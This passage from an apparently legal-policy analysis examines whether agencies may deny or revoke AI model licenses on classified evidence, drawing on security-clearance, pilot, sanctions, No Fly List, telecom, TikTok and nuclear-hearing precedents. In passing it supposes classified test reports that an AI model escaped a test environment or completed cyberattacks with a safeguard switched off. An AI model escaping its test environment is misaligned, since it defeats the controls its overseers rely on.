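A year later, officials sent Greene's lawyer a list of charges 19 days before a new hearing. One charge was that many "apparently reliable witnesses have testified" to his political sympathies. In the Supreme Court's *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), Chief Justice Earl Warren noted that the record did not show that any witness had testified about this. At most, people had made statements to investigators. A summary can make secret evidence look stronger than it is, and the person who receives it cannot tell.

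Warren called it an "immutable" principle that when the government seriously injures someone because of disputed facts, it must disclose its evidence so that the person can show that it is untrue. But he held only that neither Congress nor the President had explicitly authorized the Defense Department to take away a person's profession without letting him confront his accusers, not that the Constitution forbade what had happened to Greene. The Court would not infer that authority from general orders on protecting secrets or from Congress's continued funding of the program. Two years later, in a case about a cook barred from a naval gun factory, the Court described *Greene* as a ruling about missing authorization.

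The government can meet that requirement easily. President Eisenhower did so in 1960 with an executive order that let contractors' employees cross-examine their accusers, with exceptions for some secret sources.

*Greene* would still help an AI developer if an agency invented its own procedure for using secret evidence. Executive Order 14409 provides for a classified benchmark but disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing, so it is hard to read it as authorizing Commerce to block a model because of an undisclosed score. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce from the usual hearing rules, but that does not necessarily mean Congress approved decisions based on secret evidence. The government would answer that *Greene* protected an individual's career and a company selling software has less at stake.

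### How far Egan's deference goes

Government lawyers rely more on the Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job as a laborer at a naval base for Trident submarines because the Navy denied him a security clearance. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews the dismissal of federal employees. The Court held that the Board could not examine whether the Navy was right to deny the clearance. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that people who lose their jobs can usually have the decision reviewed, but that this presumption "runs aground when it encounters concerns of national security" (quoted in Fed Circuit Blog's *Department of the Navy v. Egan*).

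Justice White, dissenting with two colleagues, replied that the civil service laws already protected secrets while giving employees a hearing on the reasons for their dismissal. He saw no need to rewrite those laws in the name of national security.

*Egan* strongly supports deference but offers little support for secret evidence, because the Navy told Egan its concerns. He answered that he had served his time for his convictions, that he had misunderstood a question about older ones, and that alcohol had not been a problem for three years. He also sent favorable statements from supervisors. According to the Supreme Court, the Navy read all this and rejected it. The case was about who should make the final judgment on facts both sides knew.

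*Egan* also concerned access to the government's own secrets. An AI license would let a company sell its own product, so a court has less reason to treat the decision as purely the executive's. *Egan* may matter more to a developer if the government refuses to give its lawyer a clearance, because the lawyer will have great difficulty challenging the refusal.

### What the pilots were told

Captains Tarek Jifry and Maan Zarie were Saudi citizens who flew outside the United States on pilot certificates from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In August 2002 the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) asked the FAA to revoke the certificates, writing that "based upon information available to us," the two men posed a security risk. They were among 11 certificate holders flagged the same day, none of them US citizens, according to AVweb's *Can Order FAA To Pull Certificates*.

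The pilots appealed, and in January 2003 an administrative law judge ordered the agencies to list the documents they were withholding and to make key witnesses available for questioning. A week later, the FAA dropped the case. On the same day, without public comment, it issued a new rule under which it would automatically suspend any pilot the TSA named as a threat. The TSA immediately named Jifry and Zarie again.

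An official wrote to each pilot that he had personally reviewed the materials and "determined that you pose a security threat." The pilots asked for those materials and received some documents, but the factual basis for the decision was classified and withheld. When they appealed the suspensions, the judge ruled that the only question was whether the TSA had properly notified them in writing that they were threats, which it had. The pilots also sent the TSA sworn denials and complained that they could not rebut specific allegations they had never read. The agency's deputy administrator reviewed the record afresh and confirmed the finding in May 2003.

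### How the court weighed the pilots' case

The pilots lost again in the D.C. Circuit in *Jifry v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2004). Judge Judith Rogers applied the Mathews test and concluded that the pilots' interest in flying foreign aircraft abroad was minor compared with the government's interest in keeping terrorists from using planes as weapons.

She barely discussed the risk of error. "Whatever the risk" was, she wrote, the pilots had filed a written reply, a senior official had taken a fresh look, and the judges had read the classified reports in private. In her view, substitutes for disclosure might be impracticable, and precedent made them unnecessary.

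The judges read the record and found it short and the reason for the TSA's conclusion "obvious." That is some reassurance. But the TSA only had to suspect the pilots of posing a threat, and its deputy administrator said he had chosen to "err on the side of caution." A judge can confirm that a report supports a suspicion without learning whether the report is true. After the oral argument, the pilots submitted information that they had known since 2001 but had not raised before. The court refused to consider it and suggested that they send it to the TSA. The pilots might have offered it sooner if they had known what the TSA suspected.

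Rogers relied on the terrorist-designation cases and described the pilots' protections as parallel to those of the designated groups. The comparison favors the government too much, because those groups could read an unclassified record with actual allegations in it, while the pilots were told only the government's conclusion and allowed to deny it.

### Whether it mattered that the pilots were foreign

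Foreigners who live abroad and have few ties to the United States generally have no due process rights. Rogers did not decide whether Jifry and Zarie had such rights. She held that even if they did, they had received all the process they were due.

Their status probably still affected the result. The court could treat their interest as minor because they flew outside the United States. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2004) described the issue as the revocation of "pilot licenses of non-resident aliens" and urged the Supreme Court not to take the case. The Supreme Court declined to hear it.

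An American AI developer would argue that *Jifry* concerned two foreigners with little at stake in the United States. The agency would answer that the court assumed they had full constitutional rights and still ruled against them. The wording of the opinion supports the agency, but the developer has a better argument under the Mathews test, which requires a court to weigh the loss of an entire business more heavily than the loss of a certificate used abroad.

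### The hearing Congress wrote for citizens

American pilots also objected to the new system. A companion rule, the Transportation Security Administration's *Threat Assessments Regarding Citizens of the United States Who Hold or Apply* (2003), applied a similar procedure to citizens. AVweb's *Pilot (In)Security Rules Go Back For A Rewrite* describes how they could appeal only to the TSA itself and might never see the evidence.

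In December 2003 Congress gave citizens better protection in a law now codified as section 46111 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code. The FAA must still act against a certificate whenever the TSA reports that its holder poses, or is suspected of posing, a threat. If the TSA requests it, the order takes effect immediately. A citizen then has a right to a hearing before an administrative law judge, who is not bound by either agency's findings of fact.

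If the evidence is classified, the TSA may submit it to the judge, who must have the right clearance and must read it privately. On request, the TSA must give the pilot and the judge an unclassified summary of any classified information the order is based on. The judge can therefore check the summary against the original for the sort of exaggeration in Greene's list of charges. But the law sets no minimum level of detail for the summary, and it does not expressly let the judge require a better one.

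Either side can appeal to a panel whose members have security clearances, do not work for the TSA and can see all the relevant documents. The panel may reverse the decision. A pilot who appeals must receive a written explanation and the supporting documents, as far as national security and other laws permit. A federal appeals court can review the panel's decision.

The hearing under section 46111 is a much better model for AI licensing than the procedure in *Jifry*, mainly because a judge with a security clearance can disagree with the agency on the facts. The judges in *Jifry* asked only whether substantial evidence supported the agency. Section 46111 gives the hearing only to individual citizens, and foreign pilots living abroad remained under the procedure that had failed Jifry and Zarie. To adapt the hearing for AI licenses, Congress would need to decide which companies qualify and provide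 the judge with technical help.

The law does not provide for cleared counsel and does little about the timing of revocations. *Security threat determination*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, describes these cases as rare but the revocations as summary and immediate.

### The Oregon charity's guesses

The Al Haramain Islamic Foundation of Oregon ran a prayer house and distributed religious books. It shared a name and several leaders with a much larger Saudi charity. In February 2004 the Treasury office that administers sanctions froze the Oregon charity's assets without giving reasons while it investigated possible links to terrorism.

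Treasury specifically requested only one item, a copy of a Koran that the charity had given to prisoners and others. The charity guessed that officials were worried about the Korans and about a donation of more than $150,000 that it had sent to the Saudi charity for Chechnya. Only the guess about the donation was right, and Treasury confirmed it in a press release that September, when it designated the charity a terrorist organization. The charity asked for reconsideration early the next year, received no decision, and sued in 2007.

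Treasury did not state its full reasons until February 2008, four years after the freeze. It said that two men on the sanctions list controlled the charity, which it counted as two reasons, and that the charity had supported terrorists as a branch of the Saudi network. The 2004 press release had not mentioned control by either man.

### A summary or a cleared lawyer

In the Ninth Circuit's *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2012), Judge Susan Graber rejected the charity's broadest argument, that Treasury could not use classified evidence at all. That rule would have required the government either to reveal its intelligence to a suspected supporter of terrorism or to leave the suspect's money unfrozen. Every federal court to consider the argument in sanctions cases had rejected it.

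The charity had one helpful precedent. In a 1995 immigration case, the Ninth Circuit had called the use of undisclosed classified evidence "presumptively unconstitutional" outside the most extraordinary circumstances. The trial judge in that case had read the secret file and found nothing in it about what the immigrants themselves had done, only the activities of an organization to which they nominally belonged. Graber doubted that the precedent was still good law, and held that a declared national emergency over terrorism was extraordinary enough anyway. The 1995 case still shows that a judge reading a secret file alone can find such a gap. A judge could similarly notice that a file on an AI model contained intelligence about hackers but no test of the model.

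Graber agreed with the charity's narrower argument that Treasury should have tried to reduce the unfairness. She wrote that a party that doesn't know the charge may be unable to correct even simple factual errors. An unclassified summary or a lawyer with a security clearance might prevent such errors, and would also give the government better information.

Treasury had not argued that either measure would endanger national security in this case. It objected to the work involved, because it designates a large number of people and groups. Graber was unconvinced, because most of those designated are foreign, few respond, and Treasury had written a three-page summary for another American charity. Treasury had violated due process by failing to pursue either measure and by failing to give a timely statement of its reasons.

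The ruling does not entitle a company to either substitute in every case. Sometimes the subject itself is secret, and even a vague summary would reveal it. Graber also accepted that the government may have good reasons to keep a file from a cleared lawyer, and cited a case where disclosure to a few lawyers had led to a leak of military secrets. An agency should consider how much of the evidence is classified, how serious the threat is, and what would help the other side respond.

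A clearance does not entitle a lawyer to read a particular file without a need to know its contents, so Graber oversimplified in writing that a cleared lawyer poses no national security problem "by definition." In a technical dispute, a cleared lawyer who reads that a model escaped from a test environment may not know what to ask, and cannot consult the engineers who would. An AI developer would also need a cleared technical expert. Graber answered a similar worry by writing that "limited utility is very different from no utility."

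Even a short summary could tell an AI developer that a particular version of its model had completed certain kinds of cyberattack with a named safeguard switched off. The developer could then check whether customers ever had that version and could switch off the safeguard.

### Why the charity still lost

Graber found two violations of due process and then ruled that neither had made a difference. She held that in civil cases, the party complaining of an error must show that the error caused harm. The charity therefore had to prove that with proper notice and better access to the evidence, it plausibly would have changed Treasury's decision or left the decision without enough support.

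It could not do so, in her view, because one of Treasury's reasons was sound no matter what the charity might have said. The charity already knew about the Chechen donation and had failed to satisfy Treasury about it. It could not change its history, including its ties to the Saudi organization. The court had also read the classified record. The unclassified evidence was "not overwhelming," but the judges were confident about the record as a whole.

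This part of the opinion removes much of the protection that the rest provides. The charity had to prove that it would have had a good answer to evidence it still had not seen. Only the judges could compare its possible answers with that evidence, and they did not know what it might say. In fairness to the court, this charity knew the main allegation and had four years to answer it, but the rule is much harder on a party that learns nothing about the case against it.

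In *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. United States Department of State* (2010), the D.C. Circuit had refused to make that kind of prediction, although the State Department argued that the "heart" of its case was classified. The court said that a convincing reply to the unclassified material might also change the Secretary's view of the classified material. This is the better approach for AI, because if a developer can show that an unclassified test report is mistaken, the agency should have less faith in a secret report by the same testers.

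The charity did win on a separate Fourth Amendment claim, because Treasury had seized its property without a warrant.

### One sentence about Yemen

The Ninth Circuit turned its approach into a stricter test in the Ninth Circuit's *Kashem v. Barr* (2019). Four American citizens were challenging their places on the No Fly List, which bars people from commercial flights. The court held that the government may withhold a reason only if two conditions are met:

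- the reason is classified and truly implicates national security;
- no reasonable substitute, such as an unclassified summary or disclosure to cleared counsel, is possible without undue risk to national security.

The government must explain to the judge what it withheld, why it did so, and why it rejected less drastic alternatives. A witness with personal knowledge must support that explanation, and the judge should examine it critically.

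The government met these requirements in every case before the court. Three of the men received fairly specific summaries of statements they had allegedly made. The fourth learned only that the government had "concerns about the nature and purpose" of a 2010 trip to Yemen. After reading the classified file, the judges decided that the government could not safely tell him anything more.

He knew what he had done in Yemen, although he could not tell which part of the trip had worried anyone. An AI developer that received a similar statement about its model's cyber abilities would be worse off, because the statement would be about a government test that the developer did not attend.

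The pilots had also asked that their lawyers be allowed to see the classified evidence. The request failed partly because the record did not show that any of the lawyers held a clearance. A developer that expects a dispute over its license should therefore hire a cleared lawyer early and put the clearance on the record.

The ACLU (2019), which represented the men, complained that the ruling let the government hide behind "overblown secrecy claims." None of the four had been charged with a crime, and each had been unable to fly for more than nine years.

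### Whether secret evidence alone can decide a case

In *People's Mojahedin*, the D.C. Circuit came closest to addressing the hardest question when it noted that its terrorist-designation cases had left open whether due process allows a decision "relying critically on undisclosed classified material."

Judge Karen Henderson, who wrote separately, thought earlier cases had largely answered the question. The designation statute allows a decision to stand if it has substantial support in the record as a whole "or in classified information," and she emphasized the "or." (Section 1327, the law on court records in supply-chain cases, contains the same phrase.) She believed the classified file alone justified the designation, and she would have upheld it if she had been confident that the Secretary of State relied on that file.

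Henderson also cited *Jifry* as binding. Her argument had some force because the factual basis for the pilots' revocations was classified, and the majority's statement covered only cases under the terrorist-designation statute, which *Jifry* was not. In the D.C. Circuit, an agency can therefore argue that it may already revoke a license on classified evidence alone. A developer would reply that *Jifry* relied on the designation cases, which, by the court's own later account, never held that classified evidence alone was enough.

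The facts of *People's Mojahedin* support the developer's side. While the case was pending, the State Department declassified more of its evidence. One report described possible plans for an attack in Baghdad, with a caveat that the truthfulness and motives of its ultimate sources were unknown. Another described a plot for suicide attacks, and the Secretary had not indicated whether she believed it. The judges could read all of this, but they could not know whether the group had an answer to it. They ordered the Secretary to identify which sources she found credible.

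That case never produced a final answer. Almost two years later, the Secretary still had not made a new decision, so the D.C. Circuit (2012) gave her four months to make one. She removed the group from the list before the deadline.

*Kashem* did not settle the question either. The court remarked that the government had not withheld "the sole or predominant reason" for listing the men. That is hard to reconcile with the case of the man who had gone to Yemen, unless the court counted a bare reference to his trip as disclosure of the reason. The remark suggests that the Ninth Circuit would scrutinize a case more closely if the government had disclosed nothing substantive.

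Under current case law, a court would probably uphold a license denial based entirely on classified evidence if the danger were grave and the judge were convinced that no summary was possible. It should be less willing if the agency had never tried to write one. The two appeals courts disagree about whether an agency must try, since *Jifry* treats substitutes as unnecessary and *Al Haramain* requires an agency to pursue them. A developer in California would therefore prefer to sue there, as Anthropic did over one of its supply-chain designations. Congress could remove that choice by sending all AI licensing cases to the D.C. Circuit, as it did for section 4713 exclusions.

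An agency can also avoid the issue by including one unclassified reason that is strong enough to support the denial without the classified evidence.

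## How China Telecom and TikTok were decided without the classified file

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had classified evidence against China Telecom when it revoked the company's American licenses in 2021, but it wrote its decision so that the unclassified evidence alone would support it. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision on the unclassified evidence, without deciding whether the classified evidence could have justified it. Judges also upheld the law against TikTok in 2024 and 2025 without relying on classified evidence. An agency with a classified file is safest relying on unclassified evidence, as long as that evidence is strong enough. Sufficient unclassified evidence may be harder to assemble for an AI model than for a telephone company.

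### China Telecom's licenses and the letter behind them

Section 214 of the Communications Act of 1934 requires a carrier to have FCC authorization to operate a communications line. The FCC gives every carrier blanket permission for domestic lines but requires a specific authorization for international ones, and it can revoke either to protect the public interest. China Telecom (Americas), a Delaware company that the Chinese government ultimately owns, had the domestic permission and two international authorizations.

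China Telecom's international authorizations depended on a three-page letter it sent to the Justice Department, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security in 2007. In it, the company promised to take "all practicable measures" to prevent unauthorized access to its US customer records, and to tell those agencies whenever it applied to the FCC.

In April 2020 six executive agencies, including the Departments of Justice, Defense and Homeland Security, recommended that the FCC revoke China Telecom's international authorizations. They attached a classified appendix but said the unclassified material was sufficient by itself. The Justice Department also gave notice that it would use evidence from electronic surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

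The FCC ordered China Telecom to show why it should keep its licenses, and the company answered with a 72-page brief and 15 exhibits. In December 2020 the FCC set out its preliminary reasons in writing and opened a full revocation proceeding. It received more than 150 public comments and another 62 pages from China Telecom. In November 2021 the FCC revoked all the licenses and gave the company 60 days to stop service.

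China Telecom filed parts of its answers to the FCC in confidence and objected when the Justice Department asked to see them. The FCC overruled the objection, a federal appeals court refused to intervene, and FCC staff gave the department the material. An AI developer should similarly expect that what it tells a licensing agency in confidence may reach the intelligence agencies.

### Eight blank paragraphs

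The FCC's *Order on Revocation and Termination* (2021) states in its opening paragraph that the decision rests on "the totality of the extensive unclassified record alone." A short section near the end, headed "Additional Evidence (Classified)," explains that the unclassified information would justify the same result and that the classified filing provides further support. The next eight numbered paragraphs are blank in the public version.

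In China Telecom, the FCC used the classified evidence as an extra reason, but a court could ignore the paragraphs that discuss it without leaving a gap in the argument. The Pentagon's public argument about DJI, the drone maker, has such a gap because the Pentagon blacked out its whole explanation on one point.

Judge Edwards (2022), in *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, wrote that the court had given the classified record no weight in deciding whether the evidence supported the revocation. The open grounds were:

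- **Ownership.** The Chinese government owned the company. Most of its direct parent's officers and directors held the same posts at a state-owned entity higher up, and they approved its major decisions.
- **Foreign law.** A 2017 Chinese statute required the country's telecommunications companies to cooperate with state supervision and inspection of their cybersecurity.
- **Technical access.** China Telecom could collect call records, monitor unencrypted traffic and reroute American communications through China.
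- **Broken promises.** Foreign affiliates could reach US customer records through a shared database, and the company had not told the security agencies about two FCC applications.

The FCC also found a lack of candor, but Edwards did not need that finding because he held that the security risk and the broken promises were each sufficient. A license denial with two independent grounds, each supported by unclassified evidence, can stand without the classified file even if one ground fails.

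China Telecom argued that the security risk was speculative because the FCC had not shown that China had misused the company's network. Edwards answered that the FCC "need not wait for a risk to materialize" before revoking a license, and pointed to recent indictments of Chinese intelligence officers and hackers.

### Why written papers were enough

China Telecom wanted a live hearing before a neutral judge, with the right to demand documents and question witnesses. The FCC replied that the Communications Act prescribes no procedure for revoking a section 214 authorization. The agency's rules for trial-style hearings cover radio station licenses, and it had previously revoked several section 214 authorizations based on written submissions alone.

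Edwards applied the Mathews test to the constitutional claim. He accepted that China Telecom had a significant interest in its licenses, even though the FCC could always revoke them in the public interest. An AI developer with a revocable license can cite this against *Dames & Moore*, the Iran hostage case that casts doubt on such a developer's claim. But it should do so cautiously, because the court seems to have treated China Telecom's interest as conceded.

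The second factor decided the case. China Telecom disputed the conclusions the FCC drew from its ownership, the text of Chinese law and the capabilities of its equipment, but not those underlying facts, and cross-examination is of little help with such a dispute. The company could not name any unclassified document it had asked for and been refused, or explain what it would have done at a live hearing that it could not do in writing. The FCC had given it all the unclassified evidence the agency considered, as *Ralls* requires, before the licenses ended.

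The Administrative Procedure Act would normally have required the FCC to give China Telecom a chance to comply, but the FCC argued that public safety excused it from doing so. Edwards found that the FCC had offered several such chances anyway, and that China Telecom could do nothing about the main problem, its owner.

### The judges read the file anyway

China Telecom argued that the classified record might contain something in its favor. The judges therefore read the whole record in private and reported finding nothing "potentially exculpatory."

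This gives an agency less freedom than the phrase "unclassified record alone" suggests, because a court may still check whether the secret file undermines the unclassified case. An AI developer should ask for the same check even if the agency says it did not rely on secret evidence. The file might include a second test in which the model failed to complete the attack. A judge reading the file alone could easily miss that result if it were one line in a table of scores.

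The government had also asked a federal trial court to rule that its surveillance was lawful. The court did so and held that due process did not entitle China Telecom to see the results. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit threw out that ruling as moot because the revocation had already survived without the classified evidence, according to JURIST's *US appeals court rejects China state-owned company's challenge to FCC revocation* (2022). The government therefore did not have to defend its secrecy on appeal, but it lost a favorable precedent.

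### Pacific Networks and the value of a misleading answer

Pacific Networks and its subsidiary ComNet, which sold international calling cards, lost their licenses in March 2022. The Chinese government held a controlling interest in both through a chain of affiliates. This time the security agencies never formally recommended revocation, since the FCC had given them only a month to answer specific questions. Judge Katsas (2023), in *Pacific Networks Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission*, upheld the revocation without mentioning any classified evidence. (He also wrote the 2026 majority opinion against Anthropic.)

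The FCC had explained the security risk over 62 pages. ComNet kept records of whom its American customers called, when and for how long, and it could listen to the calls. Courts and Congress had already described publicly how much such records can reveal, so the FCC did not need intelligence reports to show why China might want the records.

The companies had also misled the FCC. When asked to name the senior managers of every entity with a stake of 10 percent or more, they named only those of Pacific Networks' direct parent. They submitted an ownership chart that left out the Chinese government. They described themselves as independent of their foreign affiliates, although one affiliate managed access to their US customer records.

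The companies pointed out that the FCC had never revoked a section 214 license for misrepresentation alone, and that earlier offenders had paid fines. Katsas replied that those cases involved no threat to national security, and that such a threat makes dishonesty more serious. The companies' dishonesty also ruled out a compromise, because the FCC could not watch everything they did and would have had to trust them under any agreement short of revocation.

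Evidence of this kind comes mostly from the company's own filings, which the company cannot claim it has never seen. The same approach worked in the Ninth Circuit, which upheld the revocation of a third Chinese-owned carrier's licenses in *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024). The court also held, over one dissent, that the power to issue these licenses implies a power to revoke them. If an AI statute mentions only granting licenses, Congress could therefore give the agency more power to withdraw them than it intended.

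### TikTok and the redacted declarations

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok from January 19, 2025, unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users challenged the law, mainly under the First Amendment. Although the case did not involve a license, the law's practical effect on TikTok was close to that of a license denial, and the government defended the law partly with evidence that TikTok could not read.

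Congress had sent all challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, so there was no trial where the parties could question witnesses. Each side filed sworn statements instead. The government gave the judges classified material and gave TikTok a redacted version.

TikTok asked the court to exclude the classified material or, alternatively, to suspend the law temporarily and appoint a special master, an outside expert or lawyer who would recommend procedures or findings of fact. Lawfare quotes TikTok's argument that a special master "could mitigate the prejudice" of the one-sided filing. A special master with a security clearance might have tested the secret statements more thoroughly than three judges with a full docket. The proposal does not seem to have included showing any of the material to TikTok's own lawyers.

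In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit avoided the dispute over the classified material by upholding the law on the public filings alone. It denied the request for a special master as moot. In a footnote, the judges let the government file that material and said they did not rely on it, but they did not say whether they had read it.

The public evidence was extensive. Intelligence and FBI officials described Chinese hacking and data theft, and Chinese laws that give the state access to companies' data. In 2022, at least 138 of ByteDance's Beijing employees belonged to the company's internal Communist Party committee. TikTok's privacy policy listed much of the data the app collected from its 170 million monthly American users. To show that a sale was impractical, TikTok's witnesses testified that the American app was "highly integrated" with ByteDance. This testimony helped the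 government, because that integration was its main concern.

TikTok also knew what worried the government. Between 2021 and 2022, it had at least 14 meetings or calls with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) and drafted a detailed security agreement. Officials rejected the agreement because they did not trust ByteDance to keep it and could not monitor compliance. The judges declined to second-guess that decision, citing *Pacific Networks*.

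TikTok's *Emergency Motion for Injunction* (2024) objected to the government's "significant ex parte submissions" and said officials had admitted having no evidence that China had ever manipulated what Americans saw on the app or misused their data. The admission suggests, but does not establish, that the classified file contained no proof of past abuse. The government's case was about what China might do, and the government could argue much of it in public.

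### The Supreme Court and Justice Gorsuch

In the last part of the *Firebaugh v. Garland Reply Merits Brief* (2025), the users' lawyers argued that the justices should not consider any classified evidence. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before it took effect. The Court stated in a footnote that its decision rests on the public record, "without reference to the classified evidence."

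Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result and wrote separately that he was pleased the Court had left the classified evidence aside. He wrote that secret evidence in court raises "obvious constitutional concerns" and quoted *Greene v. McElroy* on the need to let people show that the evidence against them is untrue. He thought there might be a way to use classified evidence while giving the other side a similar opportunity, and suggested that Congress or the judiciary's rules committee consider one.

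No other justice joined him, and he described his observations as tentative after a two-week case. Still, his opinion shows that at least one justice is open to the argument that *Greene* expresses a constitutional principle, though the 1959 decision rested on narrower grounds. The Court itself found only that it did not need secret evidence, and did not hold that judges must ignore it.

### Whether an AI agency could do the same

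Suppose an agency wants to revoke an AI license because of a classified test and looks for unclassified grounds for the same decision.

| Open ground in these cases | AI counterpart | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government ownership | A foreign state that controls the developer | Does not apply to most leading American developers |
| Broken promises to the security agencies | Missed incident reports, or weak protection of the model's weights | The developer can fix the problem and ask for the license back |
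| Misleading answers | False statements about safeguards or test results | The agency may need secret test results to prove the statement false |
| Technical access to calls and records | Ability to carry out cyberattacks or help make a weapon | The proof may be classified |

The second row is the most promising for an agency. If a license requires a developer to report serious incidents within a set time, the agency can prove a late report with two dates. It can prove weak security with an audit that the developer has read. But Executive Order 14409 imposes no such duties, so a federal agency would first need license conditions or a new statute that does.

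Even a proven violation may not justify stopping the model. *Pacific Networks* upheld a revocation, although earlier offenders had only paid fines, because of the threat to national security. In AI, that threat usually comes from what the model can do. Filing a late report about a model that writes advertising copy would probably bring a fine. To justify revocation for the same lapse, the agency would have to show that the model is dangerous, and the proof may be the classified test. The unclassified violation would then support the denial only in combination with the classified evidence.

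This difficulty did not arise in the telecommunications cases because nobody disputed the technical facts. A company that carries calls can record them. The uncertain part was the FCC's prediction of what the Chinese government would do, and courts defer heavily to such predictions. By contrast, testers can measure whether an AI model can break into a network, and developers will often contest the measurement. A court has less reason to accept an agency's "informed judgment" when the agency has a test result and will not disclose it.

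Evidence of a dangerous capability will sometimes be public. Developers publish safety reports, and Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 because of its hacking skills, so Commerce could have established that capability without secret evidence. An agency could also commission two versions of a test, keep the harder one classified and cite the other. But the unclassified version would have to distinguish the model from its rivals, or the developer could give the same reply that Anthropic gave about Fable 5.

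Some findings may have no open equivalent. A test of whether a model can supply the missing step in making a pathogen cannot safely be published, and a milder version might not measure that ability. The agency then has to use the closed record, offer a summary or cleared counsel, and accept the legal risks of relying on wholly classified grounds.

Building such a record also takes time. The FCC revoked China Telecom's authorization almost 19 months after the agencies recommended it, and the company kept operating throughout. Commerce shut down Fable 5 within hours of its first call to Anthropic. An agency that fears an attack next week can't build a record like the FCC's before acting, but it could issue a temporary order and build the record afterward. It could also audit developers' security and reporting in ordinary times, so that the open evidence is already on file when a crisis comes.

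### Whether the open reasons are the real ones

An agency that has read an alarming secret report may decide to revoke a license and only then search the file for a justification, such as a late form. The developer gets a fair hearing about the form, but the hearing doesn't cover the report that led to the decision. China Telecom suspected something similar and complained that the outcome was "preordained."

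The objection has some force even where the agency is honest. The FCC defers to the security agencies' expertise, and those agencies had read the surveillance evidence before they wrote their unclassified recommendation. Their confidence may have come partly from material that China Telecom could not answer. Putting the classified evidence in a separate appendix does not easily remove that influence.

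A sufficient reason for an agency's decision remains valid even if the agency also had another one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a case about a citizenship question on the census, the Supreme Court said that courts may not reject an agency's stated reason merely because the agency might also have had unstated ones. But the Court rejected the stated reason in that case because the evidence showed that officials had contrived it. Judge Lin's finding that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic also shows that a court can examine the motive behind a national security claim.

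In the TikTok case, the government gave two reasons for the law, data collection and the risk that China would manipulate content. TikTok argued that Congress would not have passed the law without the second, which raised harder free speech problems. The justices found that Congress would have passed it because of data collection alone. The House committee report dealt overwhelmingly with data, no legislator seemed to have disputed the data risk, and both chambers passed the law by large bipartisan majorities.

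A judge could likewise ask an AI agency whether it would have reached the same decision without the classified file, but should not rely on the agency's answer alone, since any agency can say yes. How the agency has treated other companies is better evidence. The FCC had already refused China Mobile a license in 2019 over Chinese government control, and it later revoked those of Pacific Networks and China Unicom. The Pacific Networks revocation survived in court without any apparent use of classified evidence, which makes it easier to believe that ownership and access were enough to justify revoking China Telecom's license. If an AI agency revokes one developer's license over a late report but fines three others for the same thing, a judge should ask what else was in the file.

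The government's later conduct can also suggest whether the classified evidence mattered. President Trump postponed enforcement of the TikTok law several times in 2025, which fits poorly with the urgency of the government's case, though it is weak evidence of why Congress passed the law. China Telecom could not change its owner and reapply, but an AI developer can test the agency's reasons more directly by correcting the late reports, improving its security and applying again. If the agency still refuses, it will have to find another unclassified reason or admit that the classified one mattered.

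## Nuclear license hearings that admit classified evidence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and nuclear fuel plants, requires everyone in its hearings to avoid classified evidence where they can. Its written rules for cases where they can't are the most detailed of any US licensing agency's. Each party receives an unclassified statement of the classified evidence, and lawyers and experts with security clearances can usually read the original. If a party never got to read it, the judges must consider that when deciding how much weight to give it. An AI agency could copy most of this, but the rules depend on companies being able to wait months for their lawyers and experts to get clearances.

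### Hearing rules under revision

In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations, streamline its public hearings and decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. That November, the agency rescinded a "discrete number" of its procedural rules, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025). A larger revision followed on October 30, 2026. Hearings used to begin only after NRC staff had finished their technical review, but will now begin as soon as practicable after the judges accept a disputed issue, called a contention, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

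Gayed (2026) told investors in *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* that the new rule took effect on December 3. The rule's targets for finishing a case, counted from the hearing notice, are 262 days for the most complex cases, 217 days for most renewals and amendments, and 147 to 162 days for the simplest.

The NRC's rules on classified evidence are in subpart I of part 2 of its regulations (sections 2.900 to 2.913). eCFR's *Special Procedures Applicable to Adjudicatory Proceedings Involving Restricted Data* gives the text as of July 14, 2026, and neither Gayed nor Newsroom America mentions a change to subpart I in the new hearing rule. Most of the subpart dates from 1976. One definition still refers to an executive order on classification that President Clinton replaced in 1995, which suggests that few people have had reason to read the rules closely.

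Classified evidence is most likely in cases about uranium enrichment, because the design of the machines is secret. According to Gayed, the new rule moves these cases from formal, trial-style hearings to a simpler procedure. Someone may challenge that change, because in March the NRC's own proposal, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), described the prevailing view that informal hearings satisfy the Atomic Energy Act in every case except enrichment plants. Subpart I covers both kinds of hearing, so the protections described below should apply either way.

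### Describing the secret evidence

Suppose NRC staff oppose a license for an enrichment plant because of an intelligence report that one of the applicant's suppliers leaked centrifuge designs. Section 2.906 requires the staff to make their case without the report if that is practicable. If it isn't, they must file an unclassified notice of intent before using the report. As far as secrecy allows, the notice states the subject of the evidence, its highest classification level, the stage at which the staff expect to use it and its relevance to the dispute.

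The same duty applies to the applicant and to any opponent who has joined the case. A party that discovers partway through the case that it needs classified evidence must promptly tell the others in writing. Without a notice, the presiding officer (usually a licensing board of three judges) may admit the evidence only if it is clear that this would not harm any party or the public interest.

When the staff introduce a classified report, section 2.910 requires them to give the board and every party an unclassified statement that sets out the information "as accurately and completely as possible." The board hears any changes the parties suggest before deciding whether the statement can replace the report without prejudice to anyone. If it can, the board excludes the report from the record, and everyone argues from the same text. If the statement leaves out something relevant and material, the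 board must explain why it is inadequate, and the Commission can review that ruling.

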